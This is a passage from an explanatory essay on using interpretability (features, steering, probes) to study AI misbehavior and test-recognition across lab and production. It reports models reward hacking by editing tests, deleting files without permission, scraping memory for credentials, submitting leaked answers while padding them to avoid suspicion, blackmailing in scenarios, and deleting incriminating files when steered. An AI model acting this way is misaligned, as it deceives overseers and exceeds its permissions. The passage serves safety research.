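For example, with invented numbers, if *g*·*d* is −0.2 and (*a* − *ā*)·*d* is 3, then δ is 0.6. Without the feature's extra activity, the response would be e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55 times as likely. The researchers subtract the same estimate for the good response, which removes much of what the two responses share. They then average the result over many pairs.

A feature gets a high score only if it affects the response and is unusually active, so the method favors features the model was using. Steering alone can't show that the model was using a feature. But the method's approximation assumes that *L* changes at a steady rate between the two levels of activity, and it can be badly wrong when *L* doesn't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore checked the top 100 features by steering with each one.

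They applied the method to two misbehaviors. The first was broad misalignment in a model trained to give wrong health information, which they studied using 35 pairs of responses. The second was a model sometimes validating a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which they studied using 148 pairs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument and is linked to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so they called it "provocative". Steering well-behaved models with this feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

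This is good evidence that one feature can contribute to two very different misbehaviors, which makes it a poor marker for either. If the "provocative" feature became active in a production transcript, the model might be turning malicious, flattering the user, or just helping to write an angry complaint letter.

The method suits the coding agent well. Researchers could collect lab prompts to which the agent sometimes responds by cheating and sometimes by reporting the contradictory test, do the same with production transcripts, and use one autoencoder to rank the features in both. If the "desperate" pattern ranked near the top of both lists, that would be much better evidence of a shared feature behind the misbehavior than finding the pattern active in both settings. The agent's own past responses are also suitable data, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against using another model's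 responses.

### Models that learned to cheat during training

A *reward hack* exploits a flaw in how training scores a model's work, for example by editing the tests. Wang and colleagues studied two models that had learned to do this. One was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 invented examples of cheating on coding tests. The other, from the o3-mini family, was trained in a way closer to real development. It learned by trial and error on programming tasks, with a grader that didn't detect tampering, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time.

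Both models scored 0% on OpenAI's main test for misalignment. But they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and they more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a task. The toxic persona was more active in the cheating copy of GPT-4o than in a copy trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

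OpenAI sees this as a possible early warning of misalignment, and another of its experiments supports the idea. When researchers mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the data was wrong, but misalignment didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The result is weaker evidence of a shared *mechanism*. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent facts, but not to pretend it had used a missing tool. Steering it toward a separate "deception" feature did increase that behavior. So the toxic persona can be active in a model that cheats without causing all of the model's other misbehavior. Finding it in a production coding agent would give a developer reason to test the agent more thoroughly, but not to predict that the agent will give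 malicious advice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes a larger-scale search for features of this sort in training. Researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking. They then sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activity reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded the groups in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand.

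In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched its files for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, and an observer would probably have seen nothing wrong with it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for something it represents as wrong might teach it to break other rules.

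These cases show that features can help people find episodes worth reading. Since flagging a transcript doesn't involve intervening on the features, the cases don't show that the features caused what happened.

### Real coding sessions

The evidence closest to production comes from Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Researchers collected sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had an early version of the model continue from there, with and without steering.

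Some of the steering directions represented emotions and came from stories about characters feeling them. Others were *persona vectors*, which represent personality traits and come from comparing a model's activity when it plays different personalities. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward "frustration" or "paranoia", or toward personas such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the opposite effect.

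Sessions without steering showed the same pattern. Activity in the directions for positive emotions tended to be higher before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think, and activity in the directions for negative emotions and careful personas tended to be lower. So directions that researchers derived from artificial text both predicted and affected behavior in real sessions.

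The results make it harder to generalize from the coding agent, where strengthening a "calm" pattern *reduced* cheating. The two findings don't contradict each other, because cheating and destructive actions are different behaviors and the models were different. But a developer who assumed that calmness makes a coding agent safer in general, and steered toward it in production, might have made the agent delete more files.

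A feature's effect can even change direction within one kind of misbehavior. In one session, the model had to submit signed code but lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When researchers weakened this feature, the model didn't consider the search and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misbehavior, and further strengthening led mostly to refusals.

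Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that the action is bad. In Steel's terms, the routes from this feature to misbehavior are not consonant, because some encourage misbehavior and others prevent it. Finding the feature in production would not show which effect it has there, so a researcher who planned to use it as the bottleneck would also need to know how active it is.

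Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during Mythos Preview's later training, which made it hard to attribute changes in behavior to features becoming more or less active. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from a lab study of one version to the next version in production, even if both versions have the same direction.

Features can also help locate where an episode goes wrong. In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably found the answer by accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became active. The model then submitted the leaked answer and, to avoid suspicion, gave it a wider margin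 of error than it needed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, again reports internal signs that the model represents reckless actions as transgressions while taking them. This suggests the pattern wasn't limited to one early version.

The steering results on destructive actions come only from real sessions, so they don't show whether the same features have the same effects in a constructed test. Researchers could find out by running the experiment on both. Developers already compare internal activity in tests and real sessions to see whether the model can tell them apart, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. A similar comparison of the features behind destructive actions would provide direct evidence on whether lab findings extrapolate to production. Even then, Anthropic's employees may not use Claude Code the way its customers do.

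### Taking a probe from the lab to production

Developers can run a probe on every production transcript with little extra compute, because the network has already computed the activity that the probe uses. But a probe can be very accurate in the lab without identifying a mechanism. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes were over 90% accurate on the best models but no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters.

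The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and looked for another that still detected deception. They found about 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others, which makes it less likely that deception depends on a single direction. If a model still deceives after a researcher ablates one of 100 directions, it may be relying on the other 99. It may also use none of the 100, since a probe only shows that the information is present.

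The best evidence on moving probes to production comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026). The team developed probes to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. This is misuse by people, not misbehavior by the model, but the technical problem is similar. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones, made by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The long inputs without attacks averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

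| How the probe combines scores from different tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A plain average fails on long inputs. Suppose that each of 100 tokens about an attack scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a 200-token input, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = 2, so the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token input with the same 100 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe raises no alarm.

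Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a long input has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. One version of this design flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The windowed design was a good compromise, though it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. The research informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

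Differences in transcript length could easily mislead someone comparing the "desperate" pattern in the lab and in production. Suppose the pattern crosses some threshold by chance on one token in 100,000, independently of the other tokens. It would then cross the threshold at least once in about 2% of 2,000-token lab transcripts and about 86% of 200,000-token production transcripts. A researcher who recorded only whether the pattern ever crossed the threshold might conclude that production agents are far more desperate. She could avoid this mistake by measuring the pattern over a fixed number of tokens after each failed test.

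Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic already uses features from worrying transcripts as probes on other transcripts. Length is a problem there too, because even a short transcript can contain thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. In a preliminary experiment, researchers averaged the activity over each turn of a conversation before splitting it into features. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten (74% accuracy against 95%). Averaging therefore seems to lose some of the details that a specific marker would need.

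Probes sometimes transfer well. Goodfire trained probes on synthetic data to detect personal information, then tested them on real production data. Those based on a sparse autoencoder transferred better than the alternatives. But a person can check whether a probe has correctly detected personal information, or a request to attack a website, by reading the text. There is no similarly easy way to check whether a production agent cheated *because of* the "desperate" pattern.

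### When misbehavior is rare

A marker can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it appears. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 10 million production transcripts and the agent misbehaves in 100 of them. A feature is active in 95% of those 100 and in 0.1% of the rest. The number of transcripts it flags is

0.95 × 100 + 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 95 + 10,000 = 10,095

Only 95 of them contain misbehavior, which is less than 1%.

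Real rates can be comparably low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports some rare misbehavior in internal use, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Even at 0.01%, or 1,000 cases in 10 million, only about 9% of the flagged transcripts in the illustration would be real cases. Anthropic's rule of flagging the top 1% would flag about 100,000 of 10 million transcripts if they resembled the reference set.

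The feature is still useful for deciding what to read. It reduces 10 million transcripts to about 10,000 and loses only five of the 100 cases. A second feature could reduce the number of transcripts further. If it were active in 90% of misbehaving transcripts and 0.1% of the others, independently of the first, both features would be active in about 86 real cases and 10 false ones. But the two probably wouldn't be independent. A session about computer security, for example, might activate features for both "security bypass" and "snooping" even though the agent is doing what the user wants.

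Low base rates matter less when researchers already know which transcripts contain misbehavior and want to explain it. In the aflatoxin case, researchers looked for the p53 mutation in liver tumors, not in the livers of the general population. For the coding agent, researchers would start with known cases of cheating and check whether the "desperate" pattern was active in them.

The difficulty then is choosing the right comparison. In the illustration, the feature is active in 95% of misbehaving transcripts and 0.1% of the rest, so it is 950 times as common in the former. But most of the other transcripts are of easy tasks on which nothing went wrong. Among honest attempts at equally hard tasks, the feature might be active 80% of the time. It would then be only about 1.2 times as common in the cheating transcripts, and finding it would be very weak evidence about why the agent cheated.

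### Replaying flagged transcripts

A researcher can get much better evidence that the feature contributed to a flagged case by replaying the transcript from shortly before the misbehavior, with and without the feature ablated. As a control, she also ablates a direction she found using scrambled labels.

Suppose the agent cheats in 60 of 100 normal continuations, 20 of 100 with the feature ablated, and 57 of 100 with the control direction ablated. Ablating an arbitrary direction makes little difference, so most of the fall from 60 to 20 is probably due to ablating this feature specifically.

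These numbers also help estimate whether the agent would have been honest in this case without the feature. If ablation leaves 20 cheating runs in every 100, then at most 20 of the 60 runs that normally cheat would still have cheated, and at least 40 would have been honest. So if the original run was typical of the 60, there is at least a two-thirds chance that the feature was necessary for the cheating, ignoring sampling error and side effects of the ablation.

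The researcher has to choose where to cut the transcript. If she cuts after the agent has written that it will special-case the test, the decision is already in the text, and ablating the feature may change nothing. If she cuts much earlier, the agent may cheat so rarely that she needs thousands of continuations to detect a difference. Cutting the same transcript at several points would show when the feature starts to affect whether the agent cheats.

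She should also check what the agent does when it stops cheating. If it no longer writes sensible code, it cheats less only because it has been damaged.

To compare production with the lab, she would repeat the procedure on constructed tasks. She also needs some production cases that were found without using the "desperate" pattern, such as through customer complaints or a check of randomly chosen transcripts. If she looks for cheating only where the pattern is active, every case she finds will have it, even if other agents cheat without it.

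## When the model recognizes a test

Comparing constructed tasks with production runs can mislead a researcher if the agent can tell which is which. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In Steel's method, researchers look for likely differences between source and target before comparing mechanisms, and evaluation awareness is one of the most likely sources of such differences.

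Comparing the lab with production at the bottleneck can miss the effect of test recognition. Suppose impossible tests raise the "desperate" pattern equally in both settings, but in the lab the agent also recognizes that it is being tested and so refrains from cheating. A researcher who compares the pattern finds no difference. She then assumes that the pattern affects cheating in production as it does in the lab, but recognition has changed that effect in the lab.

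### Errors in both directions

Lab results understate the risk if the model misbehaves less when it recognizes an evaluation, and overstate it if the model plays along with what looks like an obvious fiction. Suppose, for example, that impossible tests raise the rate of cheating by 40 percentage points when the agent believes the task is real. Suppose also that it recognizes 80% of lab tasks as evaluations and mistakes 5% of production tasks for evaluations.

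| Response to recognizing a test | Effect when it recognizes a test | Average effect in the lab | Average effect in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better | 10 points | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 40 = 38.5 |
| Plays along | 70 points | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 | 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 40 = 41.5 |

The effect in production is about the same in both cases, but the lab result is four times as large in one as in the other.

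Worry about understating risk has already affected what developers publish. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, because the model often remarked that they were tests. The scenarios were variations on three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognized some tests without saying so.

There are also signs that models sometimes do what a test seems to invite. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. In some transcripts, the readings suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and saw that the testers had given it an opening for an unauthorized action, yet it still took the action. In others, it seemed to recognize a test but behaved well and never mentioned it. The transcripts came mostly from an early version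 of the model and had already been flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either response is.

The 2026 paper *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* attributes some misbehavior in tests to models giving researchers what they seem to want. The instructions in its experiments tell the model either that researchers may review the conversation or that it is helping a real user.

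When a model misbehaves in a test because it is playing along, lab results overstate the risk only if the model can tell tests from real use. A model that mistakes a customer's server for a simulation could do real damage. Anthropic now measures how often models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real, and found that Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5.

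### How well models recognize tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models scored as high as 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) in *EvalDetectBench*. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

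Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. But some of this ability may have little to do with recognizing tests. In a separate experiment, the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

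The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but it usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of realistic work. A model may therefore not have a single belief about being in a test that an interpretability researcher could find.

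Models also recognize many tests without saying so. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model to classify each transcript, checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, and checked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario.

| Transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
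|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |

Some tests for reward hacking give a coding agent impossible tasks. The agent's reasoning rarely mentions alignment tests, but when asked, the model could identify every one of these transcripts as a test. It may not have recognized every test while working on it. Li and colleagues treat the answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly.

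The model's reasoning can be hard to interpret. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a period of o3's capabilities training that included no alignment tasks. Even so, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model sometimes used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, so it was hard to tell which it believed it was in. Metagaming also accompanied both good and bad behavior, so a researcher can't infer from its presence alone whether a lab result is too high or too low.

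### Correlation is not enough

Comparing how often a model misbehaves when it mentions a test and when it doesn't can mislead. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took fewer covert actions overall in samples where it mentioned a test, but there was no consistent relationship within individual scenarios. The overall correlation may have arisen because some scenarios were both easier to recognize as tests and less likely to elicit covert actions. Apollo, which tests models for deception, no longer considers this correlation clear evidence that GPT-5 behaves honestly because it recognizes tests.

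Comparisons between models have the same problem. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra probably recognized the test, since in at least half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded.

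Forkast reported that in Apollo's own tests, Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. An earlier Forkast article gave figures of 16% for Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Astra and Sol differ in many other ways, so these figures don't establish that Astra behaved better because it recognized more tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

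### Suppressing recognition

Researchers can use steering to check whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, because steering can change that recognition while leaving the scenario and the model's weights the same. The most detailed example is in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. On 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action.

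The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". They derived the other four from pairs of short prompts. For example, one direction was the difference in activity between a prompt describing an assistant undergoing testing and a prompt describing an assistant talking with a user. They then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each direction throughout its response.

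All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and produced no misaligned actions.

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to files that showed its own misconduct and could delete them without leaving a record. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from the "testing" direction, it deleted the files. This suggests that it normally refused partly because it recognized the test.

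The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test, but steering raised misaligned actions only from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned a test 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to the steering. Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained some, but not all, of the improvement in behavior during training.

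Later results are similar. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6, in which steering the model away from the "testing" direction moderately increased misaligned behavior. Random directions and the other awareness directions had much smaller effects. Li and colleagues note that *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Hua and colleagues, also found that such steering changes safety-relevant behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) rebuilt Hua's probes and used the resulting directions to steer six open-weight models.

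These experiments let a developer test whether recognition affects behavior without waiting for something to go wrong in production. They are more informative when behavior changes, because if the coding agent still never cheats after steering, it may be honest or it may recognize the test through another direction.

### What the steered model represents

The steered lab agent may resemble neither the ordinary lab agent nor the production agent that a developer wants it to stand in for. It still reads a contrived scenario, and the steering may push its activity outside the range that real use produces. When Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files, it didn't reason about the deletion at all, which was unusual for its misbehavior in such scenarios. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put it into a mode of taking every available action without considering the ethics, or may have just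 made it reason less well.

The random features are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that strong enough steering in any direction causes misbehavior, but Anthropic matched them in size to the other features, not to the four directions from prompt pairs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also used matched random directions. Steering Llama 3.1 8B between "evaluation" and "deployment" changed its behavior on three kinds of task, and the random directions reproduced none of these effects. The steering lowered accuracy on general tasks only modestly.

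But comparing a direction with random ones can't establish what it represents. A direction that restrained the agent in every setting would also outperform random ones, and so would a direction that tracked unusual text. The latter is a serious possibility because tests tend to look odd. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 classified transcripts largely by obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved school assignments and users informally trying out the model.

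Those false alarms suggest a control experiment. A researcher could derive an "exam format" direction by comparing real school assignments with other real conversations, none of them from evaluations. If steering away from this direction makes the coding agent cheat as much as steering away from the "testing" direction does, the original result is probably due to format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* uses a related method, varying a text's format and its intent independently.

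Another control is to apply the same steering to replayed production transcripts, where the agent rarely takes itself to be in a test. With invented numbers, the possible results might look like this:

| Rate of cheating | Lab, before → after | Production replays, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Steering removes recognition of a test | 10% → 40% | 40% → 42% |
| Steering weakens restraint in general | 10% → 40% | 40% → 70% |

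In the upper row, the steered lab agent ends up close to the production agent, and there is little left for steering to remove in production. In the lower row, the lab result looks just as strong, but this steering would have made the agent cheat more whether or not it had recognized a test. A researcher who ran only the lab experiment could not tell these cases apart.

### Building tests from real traffic

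Williams, Raymond and Carroll introduced OpenAI's production evaluations in December 2025. These evaluations avoid the need for steering by removing most of the signs of a test. They replace the last reply in a real conversation, as OpenAI's later simulations of deployment also do. GPT-5.2 classified simulated and real conversations as evaluations at almost the same rate.

The method may leave subtler signs. When Li and colleagues had models replace up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. A new model could in principle notice that a different model wrote the earlier replies, but this result doesn't show that it would treat the conversation as a test.

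Anthropic tried something similar for agents by building some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 5 from employees' real coding sessions. Probes for evaluation awareness could not distinguish these tests from the original sessions. The model's own ratings of how realistic each transcript was distinguished them better, but did not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. The probes and ratings disagreed partly because the original sessions, which other models had written, scored as more test-like on the probes but less test-like in the ratings. Anthropic warns that probes may pick up irrelevant concepts, and that a model asked for a rating can reason its way to a conclusion it had not reached during the task.

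For the coding agent, a researcher could take a customer's real session and change one test so that it contradicts the specification. The agent would see a real project with its usual clutter, and the researcher would still control X. This is much harder for office blackmail, because developers probably have no comparable session to start from. Researchers have to invent most of the scenario, so they still need steering to find out how much the model's recognizing the scenario as a test affects the result.

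## Predicting misbehavior that has not yet occurred

No case of office blackmail is known in production, so anyone who wants to know whether it will happen there has to make a prediction. Khosrowi accepts that Steel's method escapes the circle in many cases, but doubts that it does so here if the researcher relies on observing the target, because a mechanism that has never operated there has left nothing to observe.

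### Bed nets that nobody has received

Suppose that handing out free insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in population A. The nets help only if people hang them properly, and some people fish with them instead. Khosrowi simplifies the mechanism to X → Z → Y, where X is the distribution of nets, Z is their proper installation, and Y is malaria infection, which Z reduces. An official wants to know whether the program would work in population B, where nobody has ever had a net.

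If some households in B already had nets, she could look for two signs of the mechanism in survey data:

P(Z = 1 | X = 1) > P(Z = 1)

P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) < P(Y = 1)

The first inequality means that a household that received a net is more likely than the average household to have one properly installed. The second means that a household with a properly installed net is less likely than average to have malaria. But in B, X and Z are zero for everyone, so we have no households from which to estimate the left side of either inequality. Malaria still varies, but only for reasons other than nets. The survey would therefore be the same whether the population would hang every net or fish with every net.

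Macroeconomists call this the problem of non-excitation. A larger or more careful survey would not solve it. The official could solve it by giving nets to some households in B, but would then be measuring their effect in B directly and would hardly need the study of A.

She might instead look at how B responded to a similar program in the past, such as free mosquito repellent. Khosrowi allows for this but points out that she would have to assume the old and new programs work through the same mechanism. That assumption is about as hard to justify as the one she started with.

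### A trigger missing from every transcript

In the blackmail example, X is a situation in which the model is threatened with shutdown and has compromising information. If no production transcript contains this combination, comparing transcripts cannot show whether it would strengthen the "desperate" pattern (Z) in production, let alone whether blackmail (Y) would follow.

Unlike Z, which is zero throughout population B, the "desperate" pattern varies in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes it becoming active far into a coding session, when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. This variation looks helpful because researchers could compare production sessions in which the pattern is strong with sessions in which it is weak.

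They would learn little about blackmail, though, because in nearly all of those sessions Claude has nobody to blackmail and nothing to blackmail them with. A thousand desperate coding sessions are no evidence of what Claude would do if it also had a secret to use.

The lab evidence that Claude's internal "desperate" pattern contributes to blackmail is fairly good. In a test where Claude played an email assistant, the pattern spiked as Claude reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Across a set of similar scenarios, Claude blackmailed in 22% of runs. Strengthening the pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. But Anthropic ran these experiments on an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails in these tests. Forecasting the behavior of customers' agents from these results therefore requires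 extrapolating from one version of the model to another, as well as from the lab to production.

A researcher also has to know where in a transcript to measure the pattern. In the blackmail scenario, it first rose while Claude was reading the executive's pleading emails, before Claude had acted. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), the full paper on this research, reports a test of eight messages whose emotional tone differed from that of the reply expected from Claude. Emotion patterns were measured at the end of the user's message and again just before Claude's reply. The two sets of measurements were barely correlated (0.11), and the one taken just before the reply predicted the reply better (0.87, against 0.59 for the end of the user's message). Averaging the "desperate" pattern over whole transcripts would mostly pick out those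 in which the customer was desperate.

### Testing the halves separately

Khosrowi's argument rules out passive observation, but researchers can still experiment on parts of the mechanism. For example, the official could test part of the step from Z to Y without giving anyone a net, by catching mosquitoes in B and checking whether the insecticide kills them.

The step from X to Z depends on what people would do with the nets, which is harder to test. Khosrowi suggests asking them, or asking someone who knows the area well. People who would rather fish with a net may say so. But people may also overestimate how diligently they would use the nets, or give whatever answer gets them free nets, so it helps to ask them about their neighbors too and to compare several sources.

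A developer can do something similar with the blackmail chain:

- **From Z to Y:** Take real sessions in which the agent handles company email, strengthen the "desperate" pattern, and see whether the agent threatens anyone.
- **From X to Z:** Find real sessions containing part of the trigger, such as a message that the company is switching to another product, and see whether the pattern rises in the agent's reply. If there are no such sessions, add the message to some.

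She could also ask the agent what it would do, but the cautions about villagers' answers apply here too, and the agent might treat the question as a test.

A possibly simpler approach is to put the whole trigger into a real session and let the agent carry on. This directly tests whether X causes Y, and it makes the lab study redundant for that session, just as handing out nets in B would make the study of A redundant. The lab study would still matter for other kinds of session, where the researcher has not run the experiment.

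The drawback is that adding an affair and a five o'clock shutdown to a real session makes it look staged. If the agent then behaves well, it may have recognized a test. Testing the halves needs much less staging, because a message about switching products is ordinary office news and steering doesn't change the text.

### Why two working halves may not make a whole

Suppose both tests succeed, showing that the trigger raises the pattern in production and that raising the pattern in production leads to blackmail. These two results do not imply that the trigger would lead to blackmail in production.

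In this illustration, with invented numbers, the agent blackmails someone only if the pattern's activity exceeds 5. The trigger adds 2. Something in the lab scenario that production lacks, perhaps a countdown clock, adds 4. Steering sets the activity to 8.

| Setting | Activity | Blackmail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lab without the trigger | 4 | No |
| Lab with the trigger | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes |
| Production without the trigger | 0 | No |
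| Production with the trigger | 0 + 2 = 2 | No |
| Production with steering | 8 | Yes |

The lab study is right that the trigger causes blackmail in the lab, where it raises the activity from 4 to 6. The first half-test succeeds because the trigger also adds 2 in production. The second succeeds because 8 is above 5. Yet the trigger alone does not cause blackmail in production.

The mistake is to steer the pattern to a level that the trigger never produces. The researcher should measure how far the trigger raises the pattern in production and then steer to that level. At a level of 2, she would see no blackmail and would correctly predict none.

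Published steering strengths do not usually allow this comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues state theirs relative to the average size of the network's activity at the layer they steer. A strength of 0.5 is therefore a change half that size, which may be far larger or far smaller than the change a threat of shutdown would cause.

Strengthening a pattern too much can also hide its effect. When Anthropic strengthened the "anger" pattern moderately, blackmail became more common. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as leverage. A researcher who tested only the high strength and counted only blackmail could have concluded that anger does not contribute to it.

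Even when the doses match, the forecast can be wrong if the trigger and the steering work in different sessions. Suppose the trigger raises the pattern to 6 in 30% of production sessions, and steering to 6 produces blackmail in 20% of all production sessions. Multiplying gives a forecast of 6%, but this assumes that the two groups of sessions are independent. If the pattern rises only in sessions with a deadline, and blackmail is possible only in sessions where the agent has found a secret, the groups might not overlap at all, and the true rate would be zero. If every session in the 20% were also in the 30%, the true rate would be 20%. The researcher can narrow this range by running both half-tests on the same sessions.

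### Checking a known mechanism on unfamiliar inputs

A half-test concerns one mechanism and one behavior. Two studies from 2025 examined more generally whether knowing how a network works on familiar inputs helps predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on five tasks. One was answering questions like "Does the following item cost between $2 and $8? Item: $5." The others were working out who receives an object in a sentence, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

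In the first stage, they took an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed for the task and located its variables inside the network. The algorithm for the price question has two: whether the item costs more than the lower bound and whether it costs less than the upper bound. To find where the network represents a variable, they ran it on two questions and transplanted part of its activity from one to the other:

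*h*′ = (*I* − *P*)*h*₁ + *Ph*₂

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the network's activity on the two questions, *I* leaves activity unchanged, and *P* picks out the part that is supposed to represent the variable. They searched for the *P* that made the network's answers change as they would if it were following the algorithm. If *h*₁ comes from the question above and *h*₂ from a question whose item costs less than the lower bound, the answer should switch from yes to no.

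In the second stage, they gave the network an unfamiliar question, such as one with prices in lira, and transplanted the variable from it into several familiar questions the network had answered correctly. If the new answers matched what the algorithm implied, the network had probably computed the variable properly, so they predicted that its answer to the unfamiliar question was correct. They called this method counterfactual simulation.

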